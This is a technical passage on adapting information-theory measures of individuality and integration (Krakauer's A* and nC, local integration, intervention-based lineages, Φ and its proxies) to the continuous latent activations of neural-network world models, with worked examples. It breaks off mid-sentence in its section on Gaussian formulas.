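# Measuring Integration and Individuality in the Continuous Activations of Neural Networks

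## From a grid of cells to a vector of activations

Several measures from information theory quantify how far a group of variables forms one whole (integration) or persists as an individual distinct from its surroundings (individuality). Integration is the information a system carries as a whole beyond what its parts carry separately. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) treats a group of variables as an individual to the degree that it carries information from its own past into its future. Researchers developed these measures for systems with given parts and finitely many states. The standard example is cellular automata, which are grids of cells that switch between a few states by a fixed rule.

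While a trained neural network processes an input, each layer holds a list of continuously varying numbers, called its activation. Applying the same measures to activations requires several decisions that aren't needed for a cellular automaton.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about the value of a variable. Varley (2023), in *Information Theory for Complex Systems Scientists*, introduces it through surprise. An outcome with probability p has surprise log₂(1/p), which is zero for a certain outcome and increases as the outcome becomes less likely. Entropy is the average surprise: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has zero. Entropy is also roughly the average number of yes/no questions needed to determine the value.

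Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable from learning another: I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. In *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, Timme and Lapish (2018) describe two linked coins. Each is fair by itself, but together they land heads-heads 40% of the time, tails-tails 40%, and each of the two mixed outcomes 10%. The pair has an entropy of 1.72 bits, compared with 2 bits for two independent fair coins, so seeing one coin reduces uncertainty about the other by 0.28 bits.

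Conditional mutual information, I(X;Z|Y), is the information X gives about Z once Y is known. Suppose X and Y are separate tosses of a fair coin and Z records whether they differ, as in the exclusive-or example in *Anatomy of a Bit* (2011). X alone gives no information about Z, so I(X;Z) = 0, but once Y is known, X determines Z, so I(X;Z|Y) = 1 bit. If X, Y and Z are all copies of a single toss, the values swap, with I(X;Z) = 1 bit and I(X;Z|Y) = 0. Synergy is information available only from several variables jointly, and redundancy is information available from each of them alone. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) explains that conditioning raises mutual information where there is synergy and lowers it where there is redundancy.

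Most of the measures in this field are sums and differences of these quantities. Krakauer and colleagues, for instance, divide a system into a candidate S (the variables under test) and its environment E (everything else). The information that flows from E into S during one time step is then I(Sₜ₊₁;Eₜ|Sₜ), which measures how much the environment's current state improves a prediction of the candidate's next state, beyond what the candidate's current state already provides.

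Everything so far assumes a list of separate outcomes. For a real-valued variable with probability density f, the sum becomes an integral, h(X) = −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx, called the differential entropy, which is harder to interpret than ordinary entropy. It can be negative, which the entropy of a discrete variable cannot. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly between 0 and ½ has −1 bit. Differential entropy also depends on the units, so a length in millimetres has about 10 bits more than the same length in metres.

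Rounding links the two entropies. Sorting the values of X into bins of width Δ gives a variable whose ordinary entropy is about h(X) + log₂(1/Δ). Each halving of the bin width adds about one bit, without limit, so a real number at full precision has infinite entropy. Mutual information usually converges as the bins shrink, because the log₂(1/Δ) terms cancel in H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). The cancellation fails when one continuous variable is an exact function of the other, as is normally the case inside a network.

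### World models and latent states

A world model is a network trained to predict how some world changes, often given an agent's actions. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) gives the usual vocabulary. The agent chooses actions to accomplish a task. The world, often a game or a simulator, has a state, such as the positions and velocities of its objects. The agent receives only an observation, for example a camera image. (Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, uses "environment" for this outside world. In the individuality literature the word covers whatever lies outside the candidate, which can be another part of the same network.)

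Predicting every pixel of the next image is expensive and mostly unnecessary. Ha and Schmidhuber's design of 2018, with which *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) begins its history, therefore has three components: one network compresses the image into a short vector, a second predicts the next vector, and a simple linear controller picks actions. The short vector is the latent state, zₜ. PlaNet and the Dreamer series of agents developed the idea into the recurrent state-space model, which splits the latent state in two. In the equations that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, with m for the memory, the update runs

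mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), then zₜ ~ p(zₜ | mₜ).

The memory m is a fixed function of the previous step and the action a. The network samples z from a distribution that depends on m, and z represents what is uncertain in the model.

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) warns against confusing the latent state zₜ with the true state of the world, because the network constructs zₜ from the agent's observations and history, and the two need not match one-to-one. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) sets two conditions for a good model. The latent state should keep all the information about the true state that the observations contain, and predicting one step forward from an encoded state should agree with encoding the world after it has taken that step.

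Even perfect predictions do not determine a world model's latent state. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) defines a world model by its interface, the statistical relation between sequences of actions and sequences of outcomes, and many different internal processes generate the same interface. At one extreme, a model can store the whole history of actions and outcomes as its state. A score for integration or individuality therefore describes one particular model's internal state, and a second model with identical predictions could score quite differently.

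Much of the interest in finding entities inside world models comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a post from a 2022 research training programme, proposes to locate the human operator within an AI's world model, infer what that person values, and direct the system's planning at those values. A detector of agents might also find agents in the model's representation of itself, which could serve as a check for dangerous optimisers that training had produced by accident. *Research Agenda*, a 2025 plan for building stand-alone world models, raises the related concern that a sufficiently strong model could contain dangerous simulated agents. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a violation of a person's boundary as influence that crosses the layer of variables separating that person from everything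 else, so applying the definition inside a model requires finding the person there first.

The weak step in these proposals is picking out things in a vector of numbers. *Finding Goals in the World Model* concedes that it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations running in a neural world model. A measure of individuality seems able to do part of this job, since Krakauer and colleagues wanted a procedure that visitors to an exoplanet could use with almost no prior idea of the life they would meet. It would not do the whole job, because the definition does not require an individual to have goals.

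There is some evidence that world models represent entities. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* applies linear probes to two trained world models of games. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations, fitted to predict some property. The probes recovered object positions and scores. Shifting the hidden states along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions accordingly, so the models were using this information. Researchers have also begun to run integration measures on trained agents. *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (2026) computes one such measure on a fast and a slow latent variable across 30 random seeds.

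### What a cellular automaton supplies for free

Conway's Game of Life is a two-dimensional grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) describes the resulting patterns, including oscillators, which repeat after a fixed number of steps, and gliders, which reproduce their own shape as they travel across the grid. For such a simple world, a glider is a very clear example of a persisting individual.

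The cells are the obvious choice of parts. Each has two states, and a known rule determines its next state from the block of nine cells centred on it, so exact probabilities can be found by counting. A block of nine has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and the rule makes the middle cell alive at the next step for 140 of them, 56 with a dead centre and 84 with a live one. If all 512 patterns are equally likely, the chance of a live cell is 140/512, or about 27%.

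Balduzzi (2011), in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, turns such counts into a measure. For a deterministic rule, the effective information of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of all possible inputs to those that lead to that output. A live cell carries log₂(512/140) = 1.87 bits about the block that preceded it, and a dead cell carries 0.46. Calculating these values requires no data or estimation. The procedure is only slightly longer for systems with random elements. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* describes setting the elements into all their possible states and observing which states follow.

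Balduzzi used these tools to find a glider by comparing a 3×3 patch holding a glider at time 0 with a 3×3 patch twenty steps earlier. Balduzzi moved the earlier patch around the grid and found that effective information peaked where that patch lay on the glider's path, and fell to zero where it was too near or too far away to affect the later patch. As the distance between the patches grew, the 512 patterns of the earlier patch merged into five classes with distinct effects: the four phases of a glider, and one large class of patterns that never reach the later patch.

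The other advantage is small size. Nine cells have 511 non-empty groups and 255 ways to cut the whole block in two, so a computer can try them all. This soon becomes impractical as the number of elements grows. PyPhi, a software package for one demanding family of integration measures, took about a second on a ring of three simple logic gates, 16 seconds on five and 2.75 hours on seven. *PyPhi* (2017) puts the practical limit at 10 to 12 elements. Balduzzi also considered only two-way splits, to save computation.

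Even on the grid, where the parts are given, we still have to identify the individual. *Research Agenda* points out that a glider moves across the grid and is never a fixed set of cells, so anyone testing it has to track it from one group of cells to the next.

### What a latent vector lacks

A latent state of 1,000 real numbers has coordinates, but they may not be the right units to treat as cells. A linear probe computes a weighted sum over the whole vector, so the probing results show that an object's position is encoded along a direction in the space, but not whether any single coordinate represents it. Networks can also store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions (superposition), in which case one coordinate contributes to many features.

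The states are finite only in a technical sense. If a computer stores each of the 1,000 activations in 32 bits, the vector has at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰ states, but an entropy computed at that resolution would mostly measure digits too fine to matter. Some world models use categorical variables, each with a short list of values, for part of the latent state, and that part doesn't have this problem.

With continuous activations, we also lose exact probabilities. Balduzzi could give all 512 patterns equal weight, but no uniform distribution exists over all vectors of real numbers. The obvious replacement is the distribution that the network actually produces, which we can only estimate by running the network and recording N samples. That distribution depends on the world and on how the agent behaves in it, so a different agent in the same game yields different probabilities and possibly a different score.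 A million samples would also cover almost none of the possible patterns, since there are about 10³⁰¹ of them even if we reduce each of the 1,000 activations to "high" or "low".

The update rule can carry over from the grid to the vector. In a recurrent state-space model, the weights specify f and p completely, and an experimenter can set the latent state to any vector and compute what follows, much as with a cellular automaton. This holds only while the model runs on its own predictions. When it follows a real stream of images, a new observation enters at every step, and the weights don't determine what that observation will be. Even less of the rule is available in the encoders Zhu describes, which compute zₜ from the current observation alone. There, the actual change from zₜ to zₜ₊₁ depends on what happens in the world, and the learned predictor only approximates it. Even a known rule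 may not be local. On a grid, distance limits which groups can affect each other and so narrows the search, but in a densely connected layer every number can depend on every other after one step.

As for trying every grouping, 1,000 parts allow 2⁹⁹⁹ − 1 two-way cuts, about 5 × 10³⁰⁰.

Anyone measuring such a system must first choose its parts, such as coordinates, attention heads or learned features. They must also choose a source of noise or a resolution, because otherwise the information can be infinite, and Timme and Lapish caution that the choice of bin size can change the final result. They then need an estimator to compute a value from N samples, and its bias, or average error, depends on the method and the number of dimensions. Because nobody can check every partition, they also have to decide which cuts and which candidates to compare. Krakauer and colleagues face this last choice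 even for discrete systems, along with the choice of time scale, and they make both by trying many options and keeping those that score well. With a thousand continuous dimensions, such a search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible divisions.

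## Measures of individuality and what they assume

In the 2020 version of their theory, Krakauer and colleagues start from a single quantity, which is how well the current states of a candidate S and its environment E together predict the candidate's next state:

I(Sₜ,Eₜ;Sₜ₊₁) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁|Sₜ,Eₜ).

### Two ways to divide the credit

S and E often carry some of the same information about Sₜ₊₁, so there is more than one way to divide this total between them. The chain rule for mutual information gives two. We can credit the candidate first and leave the environment only what it adds:

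I(Sₜ,Eₜ;Sₜ₊₁) = I(Sₜ₊₁;Sₜ) + I(Sₜ₊₁;Eₜ|Sₜ).

Or we can credit the environment first:

I(Sₜ,Eₜ;Sₜ₊₁) = I(Sₜ₊₁;Eₜ) + I(Sₜ₊₁;Sₜ|Eₜ).

Krakauer and colleagues use three of these four terms as measures:

- Organismal individuality, A* = I(Sₜ₊₁;Sₜ), is how well S predicts its own next state.
- Colonial individuality, A = I(Sₜ₊₁;Sₜ|Eₜ), is what S adds to a prediction that already uses E.
- Environmental determination, nC = I(Sₜ₊₁;Eₜ|Sₜ), is what E adds to a prediction that already uses S. When nC is zero, S is informationally closed.

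A fourth measure, NTIC = A* − A, compares the first two.

The names come from a finer breakdown, partial information decomposition, which splits the total into four pieces. Two are redundancy (here called shared information) and synergy, and the other two are the information unique to S and the information unique to E. In these terms:

- A* = shared + unique to S
- A = synergistic + unique to S
- nC = synergistic + unique to E
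- NTIC = shared − synergistic

An organism, on this reading, shares a lot of information with its surroundings, acquired through adaptation or learning, and also has private information. Colonial individuals, such as many microbes, share little information with their surroundings and persist by continually regulating their exchange with them. The example of environmental determination is a vortex that a temperature gradient produces in a fluid. Krakauer and colleagues interpret a large NTIC as nature dominating nurture.

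The mutual informations give only three independent equations for the four pieces, so calculating the pieces requires an extra definition, such as one of what counts as shared. Researchers disagree about which definition to use, and continuous variables add further difficulties. NTIC avoids the problem because it depends only on the difference between two pieces.

### Three one-bit systems

Small examples show how much the measures differ. In all of them, S and E each hold one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

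| System | A* | A | nC | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S copies itself, next to an independent random E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ XOR Eₜ, with S and E independent | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| S always equals E, and both persist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first system, S predicts its own next state perfectly and E is irrelevant, so the bit is unique to S. The second is the exclusive-or (XOR) example again, so the information is purely synergistic. In the third, S and E each predict the next state perfectly on their own, so the bit is shared.

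Two different mechanisms can produce the third system's record. S might copy itself at every step, or E might persist and overwrite S at every step. As long as the two bits start out equal, both mechanisms give the same record and the same four scores. A high A* therefore doesn't show that the candidate maintains its own information.

The same thing happens in a simulation that Krakauer and colleagues ran with two units, a system S and its environment E, each in state −1 or +1. The probability that S is +1 at the next step is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)), where x = δ + αs + βe + γse. Here s and e are the current states of S and E, and δ is a constant. The weight α sets how strongly S's next state depends on its current state, β how strongly it depends on the environment's, and γ how strongly it depends on the product of the two, which acts as a noisy XOR. They varied the three weights, first with a random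 environment and then with one with memory.

Krakauer and colleagues report that when γ is zero, organismal and colonial individuals are indistinguishable in the region where both are easiest to detect. They become distinguishable as γ rises to 5. Colonial individuality is then highest where α and β are low, organismal individuality remains only where α is high, and nC becomes almost identical to A. In the environment with memory, a strong β and a low γ give a high A* but low A and nC. Krakauer and colleagues interpret this as adaptation, in which the system has internalised information that used to flow in from outside.

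A limiting case of the model suggests that interpretation is too generous. If α, γ and δ are zero and β is very large, S has no memory and copies the environment's last state. The second environment keeps its state with a probability of 98.2% per step, so successive states of S also agree 98.2% of the time. This gives A* = 0.87 bits, A = 0 and nC = 0.13, even though all the persistence is in E. In the random environment, the same rule gives A* = 0 and nC = 1. In a trained network, a unit that only relays a slowly changing input would look like an organism by this measure, so it is worth calculating A alongside A*.

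*Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) makes a general objection of this kind. The scores depend on the distribution of observed states, and so on the initial conditions and how long the system has run, whereas an organism's flexible response to its environment is supposed to be a property of the mechanism. The paper also objects that Krakauer and colleagues never calculate the shared and synergistic pieces that their interpretation relies on.

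The XOR rule shows how large the effect can be. If E is 1 half the time, A* is 0 bits. If E is 1 only 10% of the time, A* rises to 0.53 bits and nC falls to 0.47 bits. If E is always 0, A* is 1 bit and nC is 0 bits. The rule is the same in all three cases, and A stays at 1 bit.

None of these measures is enough on its own to determine the candidate's boundary. A* and A never decrease when variables are added to the candidate, so they cannot be used to decide when to stop adding them. nC can rise or fall, because it no longer counts the flow from the added variables into the candidate but now counts the flow into those variables from the remaining environment.

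### When closure is causal

Informational closure is a weaker condition than causal independence. As Krakauer and colleagues note, nC = 0 requires only that every influence the environment E has on S be predictable from S. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) work out when closure also implies something about causes. They start from the full state X of a system and a coarser description Z computed from X, just as a temperature summarises the motion of many molecules. A candidate S fits this scheme because it is a description of the whole system that leaves out E.

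Z is informationally closed if the past of X predicts the future of Z no better than the past of Z does. This differs slightly from nC = 0, which uses only the present state of S. A candidate whose present state predicts its future poorly can still be closed under this definition if its history supplies the missing information.

For the causal version, Rosas and colleagues put histories of Z into the same class if they give the same forecast for Z. They then sort the histories of X, also by their forecast for Z. If the two sets of classes match one to one, Z is causally closed, because every difference in X that matters to the future of Z already appears in Z. Their model for this is software, where the result of the command c = a + b depends on the values of a and b and not on the details of the transistors.

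They prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, which is useful because the informational version needs only predictions. But the result supports conclusions about interventions only if X includes everything relevant and the measured probabilities would still hold after an intervention. Otherwise, closure means only that Z is the best predictor available. The third one-bit system doesn't meet these conditions, because S and E never differ, so the record doesn't show what would happen if they did. A world model running on its own predictions comes closer to meeting them than one that follows real images, since the images come from outside the recorded state.

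Closure alone also admits some odd candidates. A stream of pure noise running alongside the rest of a system is causally closed, although it has no structure (its A* is zero). If a system contains two copies of one process, each copy counts as a closed level. Rosas and colleagues propose treating such copies as a single computation.

### Scoring one history

A* and related measures require S to be a fixed set of variables, which a glider is not. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that a definition of entities should allow them to have parts, to move from one set of variables to another, and to vary between possible histories. A set of variables cannot meet all of these conditions, since it is the same in every history.

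*Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2017) scores patterns. A pattern assigns definite values to some of the variables, at any places and times, and leaves the rest unspecified. For example, the cells of a glider over ten steps form one pattern. A complete history, or trajectory, is a pattern that assigns a value to every variable.

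To score a pattern, cut it into pieces and compare the probability of the whole with what it would be if the pieces were independent:

specific local integration = log₂ [ p(whole) / (p(piece 1) × p(piece 2) × …) ].

Complete local integration is the lowest value this quantity takes over all ways of dividing the pattern into parts. If that value is positive, the pattern counts as an entity, and every part of it makes the rest more likely. Biehl and colleagues give the example of a soap bubble. Half a bubble lasts for a split second, while a whole one can last for minutes, so finding one half makes the other half very likely.

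The simplest test system has two independent bits, each set by a fair coin toss and then constant for three time steps. That makes six variables, with 203 possible partitions. The pattern "the first bit is 0 at steps one and two" has probability ½, and so does each of its halves, so its score is log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit. A pattern that includes both bits at step one has probability ¼, the same as the product of its halves' probabilities. It therefore scores 0 and is not an entity, which is the right result for two processes that never interact.

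The method also finds many overlapping entities in this test. Each trajectory contains eight, four for each bit, because any two of the three time steps form an entity and so do all three. They all score 1 bit, so the score is no basis for preferring the longest.

Averaged over all the patterns the variables can form, weighted by their probabilities, specific local integration equals the total correlation between the pieces, which is the sum of their entropies minus the joint entropy. Total correlation is never negative, but the specific local integration of a single pattern can be. In a noisy version of the test system, each joint state of the two bits persists with a probability of 97% and jumps to each of the other three with a probability of 1%. A trajectory with two jumps has a probability of 0.000025, compared with 1/64 if all six variables were independent, so its specific local integration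 is about −9.3 bits when it is divided into single variables.

Biehl and colleagues also prove a theorem that gives the definition some support beyond the soap bubble. It concerns the partitions of a whole trajectory for which no finer partition has an equal or lower score. Every block in these partitions is either a single variable or an entity, and every entity in the trajectory is a block in at least one of them. Entities are therefore what we get when we divide a trajectory into parts that are as nearly independent as possible.

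Scoring patterns over time should in principle distinguish a glider that absorbs another from two gliders that collide and create a third. Biehl and colleagues say they haven't shown this, because they lack the computing power to run the measure on gliders.

In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) connect this approach to the earlier one by defining action. An entity acts at time t if some other entity could occupy the same variables in the same surroundings and then continue differently. For an ordinary agent with fixed variables, they show this is possible exactly when the environment doesn't determine the agent's next state. In a deterministic system, that amounts to A > 0.

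### From probabilities to densities

Specific local integration cannot be applied directly to activations. A continuous distribution gives every exact vector a probability of zero, so the ratio in the definition becomes 0/0. Biehl and colleagues prove that a pattern with probability p, cut into n pieces, can score at most −(n − 1) log₂ p, and this bound grows without limit as p approaches zero.

The natural repair is to use densities. Each coordinate belongs to exactly one piece, so the bin widths cancel as they do in mutual information. What remains is

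log₂ [ f(whole) / (f(piece 1) × f(piece 2) × …) ],

which doesn't depend on the units either.

The density version of the score still separates typical combinations of values from surprising ones. Suppose that two activations are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. The score is about +1.9 bits when both equal 1, and about −11.8 bits when one is 1 and the other is −1. Its average over the joint distribution is 1.2 bits, which is the mutual information of the pair.

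With continuous activations, the score no longer has a ceiling, because the ceiling depended on p. Like mutual information, the score diverges if one piece is an exact function of another. On a grid, a computer can count how often a pattern recurs, but an exact activation vector will almost never occur twice. The score therefore depends entirely on the density model fitted to the samples, including in sparse regions where the model is least reliable. Defining a pattern by ranges instead, such as "this activation is above 0.3", restores ordinary probabilities and all the theorems, but somebody has to choose the ranges.

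### Identical copies and interventions

The measures so far all need probabilities for what the system does. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) instead considers one run of a deterministic cellular automaton and what would happen if an experimenter changed it. (According to the paper's declaration, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text, under Doubrovinski's direction.) The theory replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, K(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single object, so it needs no probability distribution.

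Doubrovinski starts with the problem of identical copies. When the same pattern appears twice on the grid, a very short program can turn either copy into the other, so no measure of their contents can distinguish them. But a change to one copy affects that copy's future and need not affect the other's. Doubrovinski wants to count the copies as two individuals, whereas Rosas and colleagues want to count them as one computation.

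The basic object is a lineage, which consists of one window (a finite set of cells) at each time step. It has to meet two conditions, both with a tolerance of k bits:

- Continuity: the contents of successive windows determine each other, up to k bits.
- Integrity: if an experimenter overwrites an earlier window, a later window still reveals what the new content was. For at least three quarters of all possible overwritings, k extra bits must be enough to recover it. A program of at most k bits must also be able to find the later window.

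Two lineages belong to the same individual if overwritten content can pass between them, directly or through other lineages. The content of a lineage may change completely over time, a few bits per step. Individuals can split and merge.

Doubrovinski proves that this definition needs both information and intervention. The first half of the proof compares two rules for cells that each hold two bits. One rule leaves everything unchanged, while the other keeps the first bit in place and moves the second bit one cell to the right at each step. If the first bits form two identical patterns and the second bits are all zero, both rules produce the same run, in which nothing changes. No change to one pattern can reach the other under the first rule, but changes to the second bits can under the second rule. Any measure computed from the run alone must therefore give the same result for both systems.

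The other half of the proof shows that knowing which regions affect which isn't enough. One rule shifts the contents of every cell to the right. A second rule does the same but first reduces the bits in each cell to a single bit recording whether their sum is odd. From a suitable starting state, both rules produce the same run, and the same cells influence the same cells. But when a cell is overwritten, the first rule preserves all of its old content elsewhere, while the second preserves only one bit.

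If a network's usual inputs never activate a pathway between two groups of units, measures computed from activations recorded on those inputs cannot detect the pathway.

The main worked example is the parity rule, under which a cell is alive at the next step if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are alive now. A pattern drawn in a square of side q spreads outward along four fronts. By time q these are four separate individuals, and at every power of two from then on each holds an exact copy of the original pattern. The count of four holds for tolerances from a small constant up to about q² bits, the full information content of the square. However, Doubrovinski names the four fronts in advance, and it is still a conjecture that the definitions yield exactly four individuals when the fronts are not specified in advance.

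The example also shows why windows have to be connected. Half of the eastern front and the complementary half of the western front together contain the whole original, so they would otherwise qualify as a descendant. Doubrovinski excludes such combinations by requiring that a window cannot be split into two groups of cells with no direct influence on each other. This requirement excludes nothing in a densely connected layer, where every unit directly affects every other.

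No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but testing whether perturbations reach the later window doesn't require computing it. Doubrovinski shows that, up to small constants, these tests reduce to counting how many overwritings produce the same response in that window. If few do, the content reaches the later window, and if nearly all do, the windows are separate. An experimenter could estimate this in a network by changing activations and measuring the effect. Continuity and the information needed to locate a window do not reduce to counting.

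### What each measure takes as given

| Measure | States | Parts | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A*, A, nC, NTIC | Finitely many for S and for E | A fixed division into S and E | Joint distribution of S and E now and S one step later |
| Causal closure | Histories, sorted by forecast | A coarser description Z, chosen in advance | Forecasts from complete histories |
| Specific and complete local integration | Finitely many for each variable | Separate variables at each time step | Probability of the pattern and of every piece |
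| Lineages | Finitely many for each cell, with a deterministic rule | Cells that an experimenter can overwrite separately | None for histories, equal weight for all overwritings |

The first row is the easiest to adapt, because mutual information is also defined for continuous variables, but A* is infinite for a candidate that copies a varying real number exactly. An experimenter can set a network's activations at will, as the last row requires, but can't give all overwritings equal weight when the values are unbounded real numbers. The experimenter therefore has to choose how large the changes should be, and large ones may push the network into states it never reaches in normal use.

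The assumption about parts is harder to remove. Doubrovinski proves that the results hold under any computable relabelling of the cells, and of the states within each cell, up to small shifts in the tolerance. They need not hold under a recoding that merges cells or mixes their contents, such as a rotation of the axes of an activation space, because the theory takes as given which things an experimenter can set independently.

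## Measures of integration for continuous variables

Integration concerns how much predictive information we lose when we treat a candidate as separate parts, whereas individuality concerns how the candidate relates to its surroundings. The best-known measure of integration is Φ (phi), from integrated information theory (IIT), which claims that the amount of consciousness in a physical system is its Φ. Φ doesn't work on real-valued data, but some of the measures that IIT inspired do, and we can use them without accepting IIT's claim about consciousness.

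### Why Φ does not carry over

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, describe how Φ is calculated. The calculation assumes that one step ago the system was equally likely to be in any of its possible states. The update rule and the current state then determine how probable each earlier state was. For each way of cutting the system into parts, repeating this for each part on its own gives a second set of probabilities, and the distance between the two sets is the integrated information for that cut. Φ is the smallest such distance over all cuts. IIT also requires a search for the graining with the largest Φ, where a graining is a choice of the units, the time step and the list of states for each unit.

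Barrett and Mediano identify three places where this fails. The starting assumption requires a uniform distribution, which exists only if the states are finite in number or fill a bounded range, and a Gaussian (bell-curve) variable has no bounds. A squashing function such as tanh keeps activations between −1 and 1, but values spread evenly after the squashing were not spread evenly before it, so someone still has to choose the scale on which the distribution is uniform.

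The second problem is memory. The calculation works only if the next state depends only on the current one. Barrett and Mediano describe a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step but is recorded only as above or not above a threshold. The chance of staying above depends on how far above the number is, which the record omits. A recurrent world model running on its own predictions meets the condition if its memory is included in the state, but a coarser description of the same model may not. Lastly, the 2014 version of IIT needs a distance between states. For binary units this is the number of units that differ, but for real values several distances are reasonable and none is privileged.

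IIT has an answer to the first objection. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theory implicitly considers only discrete grainings, so it never takes a continuous variable as input. An observer doesn't choose the graining either, because the one with the largest Φ counts. Barrett and Mediano accept that a physical system might "instantiate its own maximisation" even if nobody could compute it. They also agree that a uniform distribution is the only choice that doesn't depend on what an observer knows. On memory, *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) points out that a process with finite memory becomes memoryless once the definition of its state includes enough of its past.

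The reply requires a largest value, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that one always exists. Suppose two units swap values at every step, and we divide the range of each into 2ᵏ equal levels. The pair's current state then determines all 2k bits of its previous state, while neither unit's current value alone gives any information about that unit's previous value. The 2008 version of Φ therefore averages 2k bits, which grows without limit as the levels get finer. Noise would stop the growth on a bounded range, but Tegmark finds that this version of Φ is infinite for Gaussian variables.

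Even if the defence succeeds, it doesn't provide a calculation that anyone could run on a latent state. Barrett and colleagues also object to calling the practical alternatives approximations of Φ. For one quantity to approximate another, both must be well defined and the difference between them must be bounded. They prefer the term "proxies", and a high score on a proxy is not an estimate of Φ.

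### Replacing the uniform distribution

The practical alternatives use the distribution that the running system actually produces. *Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) shows that this change splits the 2008 version of Φ into two measures. Let X be the whole system and U and V its two parts.

- Whole-minus-sum is the predictive information lost by cutting: I(Xₜ;Xₜ₊₁) − I(Uₜ;Uₜ₊₁) − I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁).
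- Stochastic interaction is the uncertainty gained by cutting: H(Uₜ₊₁|Uₜ) + H(Vₜ₊₁|Vₜ) − H(Xₜ₊₁|Xₜ).

The difference between them is the total correlation of the parts at a single moment, H(U) + H(V) − H(X). To see this, replace each conditional entropy, such as H(Uₜ₊₁|Uₜ), with H(Uₜ₊₁) − I(Uₜ;Uₜ₊₁). If the statistics are stable over time, rearranging gives

stochastic interaction = whole-minus-sum + total correlation.

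Under a uniform distribution the parts are independent, so the total correlation is zero and the two measures are equal. In recorded data the measures usually differ, and both describe what the system tends to do rather than everything its mechanism could do. A* and its relatives faced the same objection.

### One bit stored twice

Suppose U and V each hold a copy of the same fair bit, which never changes. Each part has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the pair, so the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The pair's present state gives 1 bit of information about its next state, and each part's present state gives 1 bit about that part's next state, so whole-minus-sum is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. Stochastic interaction is 0 because each part's present state determines its next state.

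Negative values of integration are hard to interpret. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) explain how these values arise in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. Their method, ΦID, extends partial information decomposition by classifying information according to how the parts hold it both now and at the next step. With two parts, U and V, information can be redundant, unique to U, unique to V or synergistic at each time, which gives 16 combinations.

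In the example, the only information is redundant at both times. The whole contains it once, but whole-minus-sum subtracts it twice, once for each part. The corrected measure adds this doubly redundant information back.

Calculating the correction requires an extra definition because there are only 15 equations for the 16 unknowns. *Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) uses minimum-mutual-information redundancy, which is the smallest of I(Uₜ;Uₜ₊₁), I(Uₜ;Vₜ₊₁), I(Vₜ;Uₜ₊₁) and I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁). All four are 1 bit here, so the corrected measure is −1 + 1 = 0.

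The same arithmetic for other small systems shows what each measure responds to. All values are in bits.

| System | Total correlation | Whole-minus-sum | Stochastic interaction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent bits that never change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One unchanging bit, copied in both parts | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A new coin toss at each step, copied in both parts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
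| V takes U's bit, U gets a new coin toss | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both bits change at random, but whether their sum is odd or even never changes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third system, nothing carries over from one step to the next, yet stochastic interaction is 1 bit. Two groups of units in a network could also score high just by receiving the same noisy input. The last two systems, both from the paper that introduced ΦID, have identical scores in every column, although in one a bit moves from U to V and in the other the pair keeps a property that neither part has alone. ΦID classifies the first as unique information that moves and the second as synergistic information that stays.

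Some evidence suggests that the corrected measure picks out interesting behaviour in larger systems. In *Integrated Information as a Common Signature*, Mediano and colleagues simulated eight groups of 32 oscillators. The corrected measure was zero when the groups were out of step, peaked in the narrow transition to synchrony, and fell again as synchrony increased further. Although the oscillators' phases are continuous, they applied the measure to binary data, with one bit per group recording whether its synchrony exceeded 0.8.

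### Formulas for Gaussian variables

If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, their covariance matrix is enough to calculate every quantity above. The covariance matrix Σ(X) lists the variances of the components of X and the covariances between them. The matrix that remains once the previous state is known is

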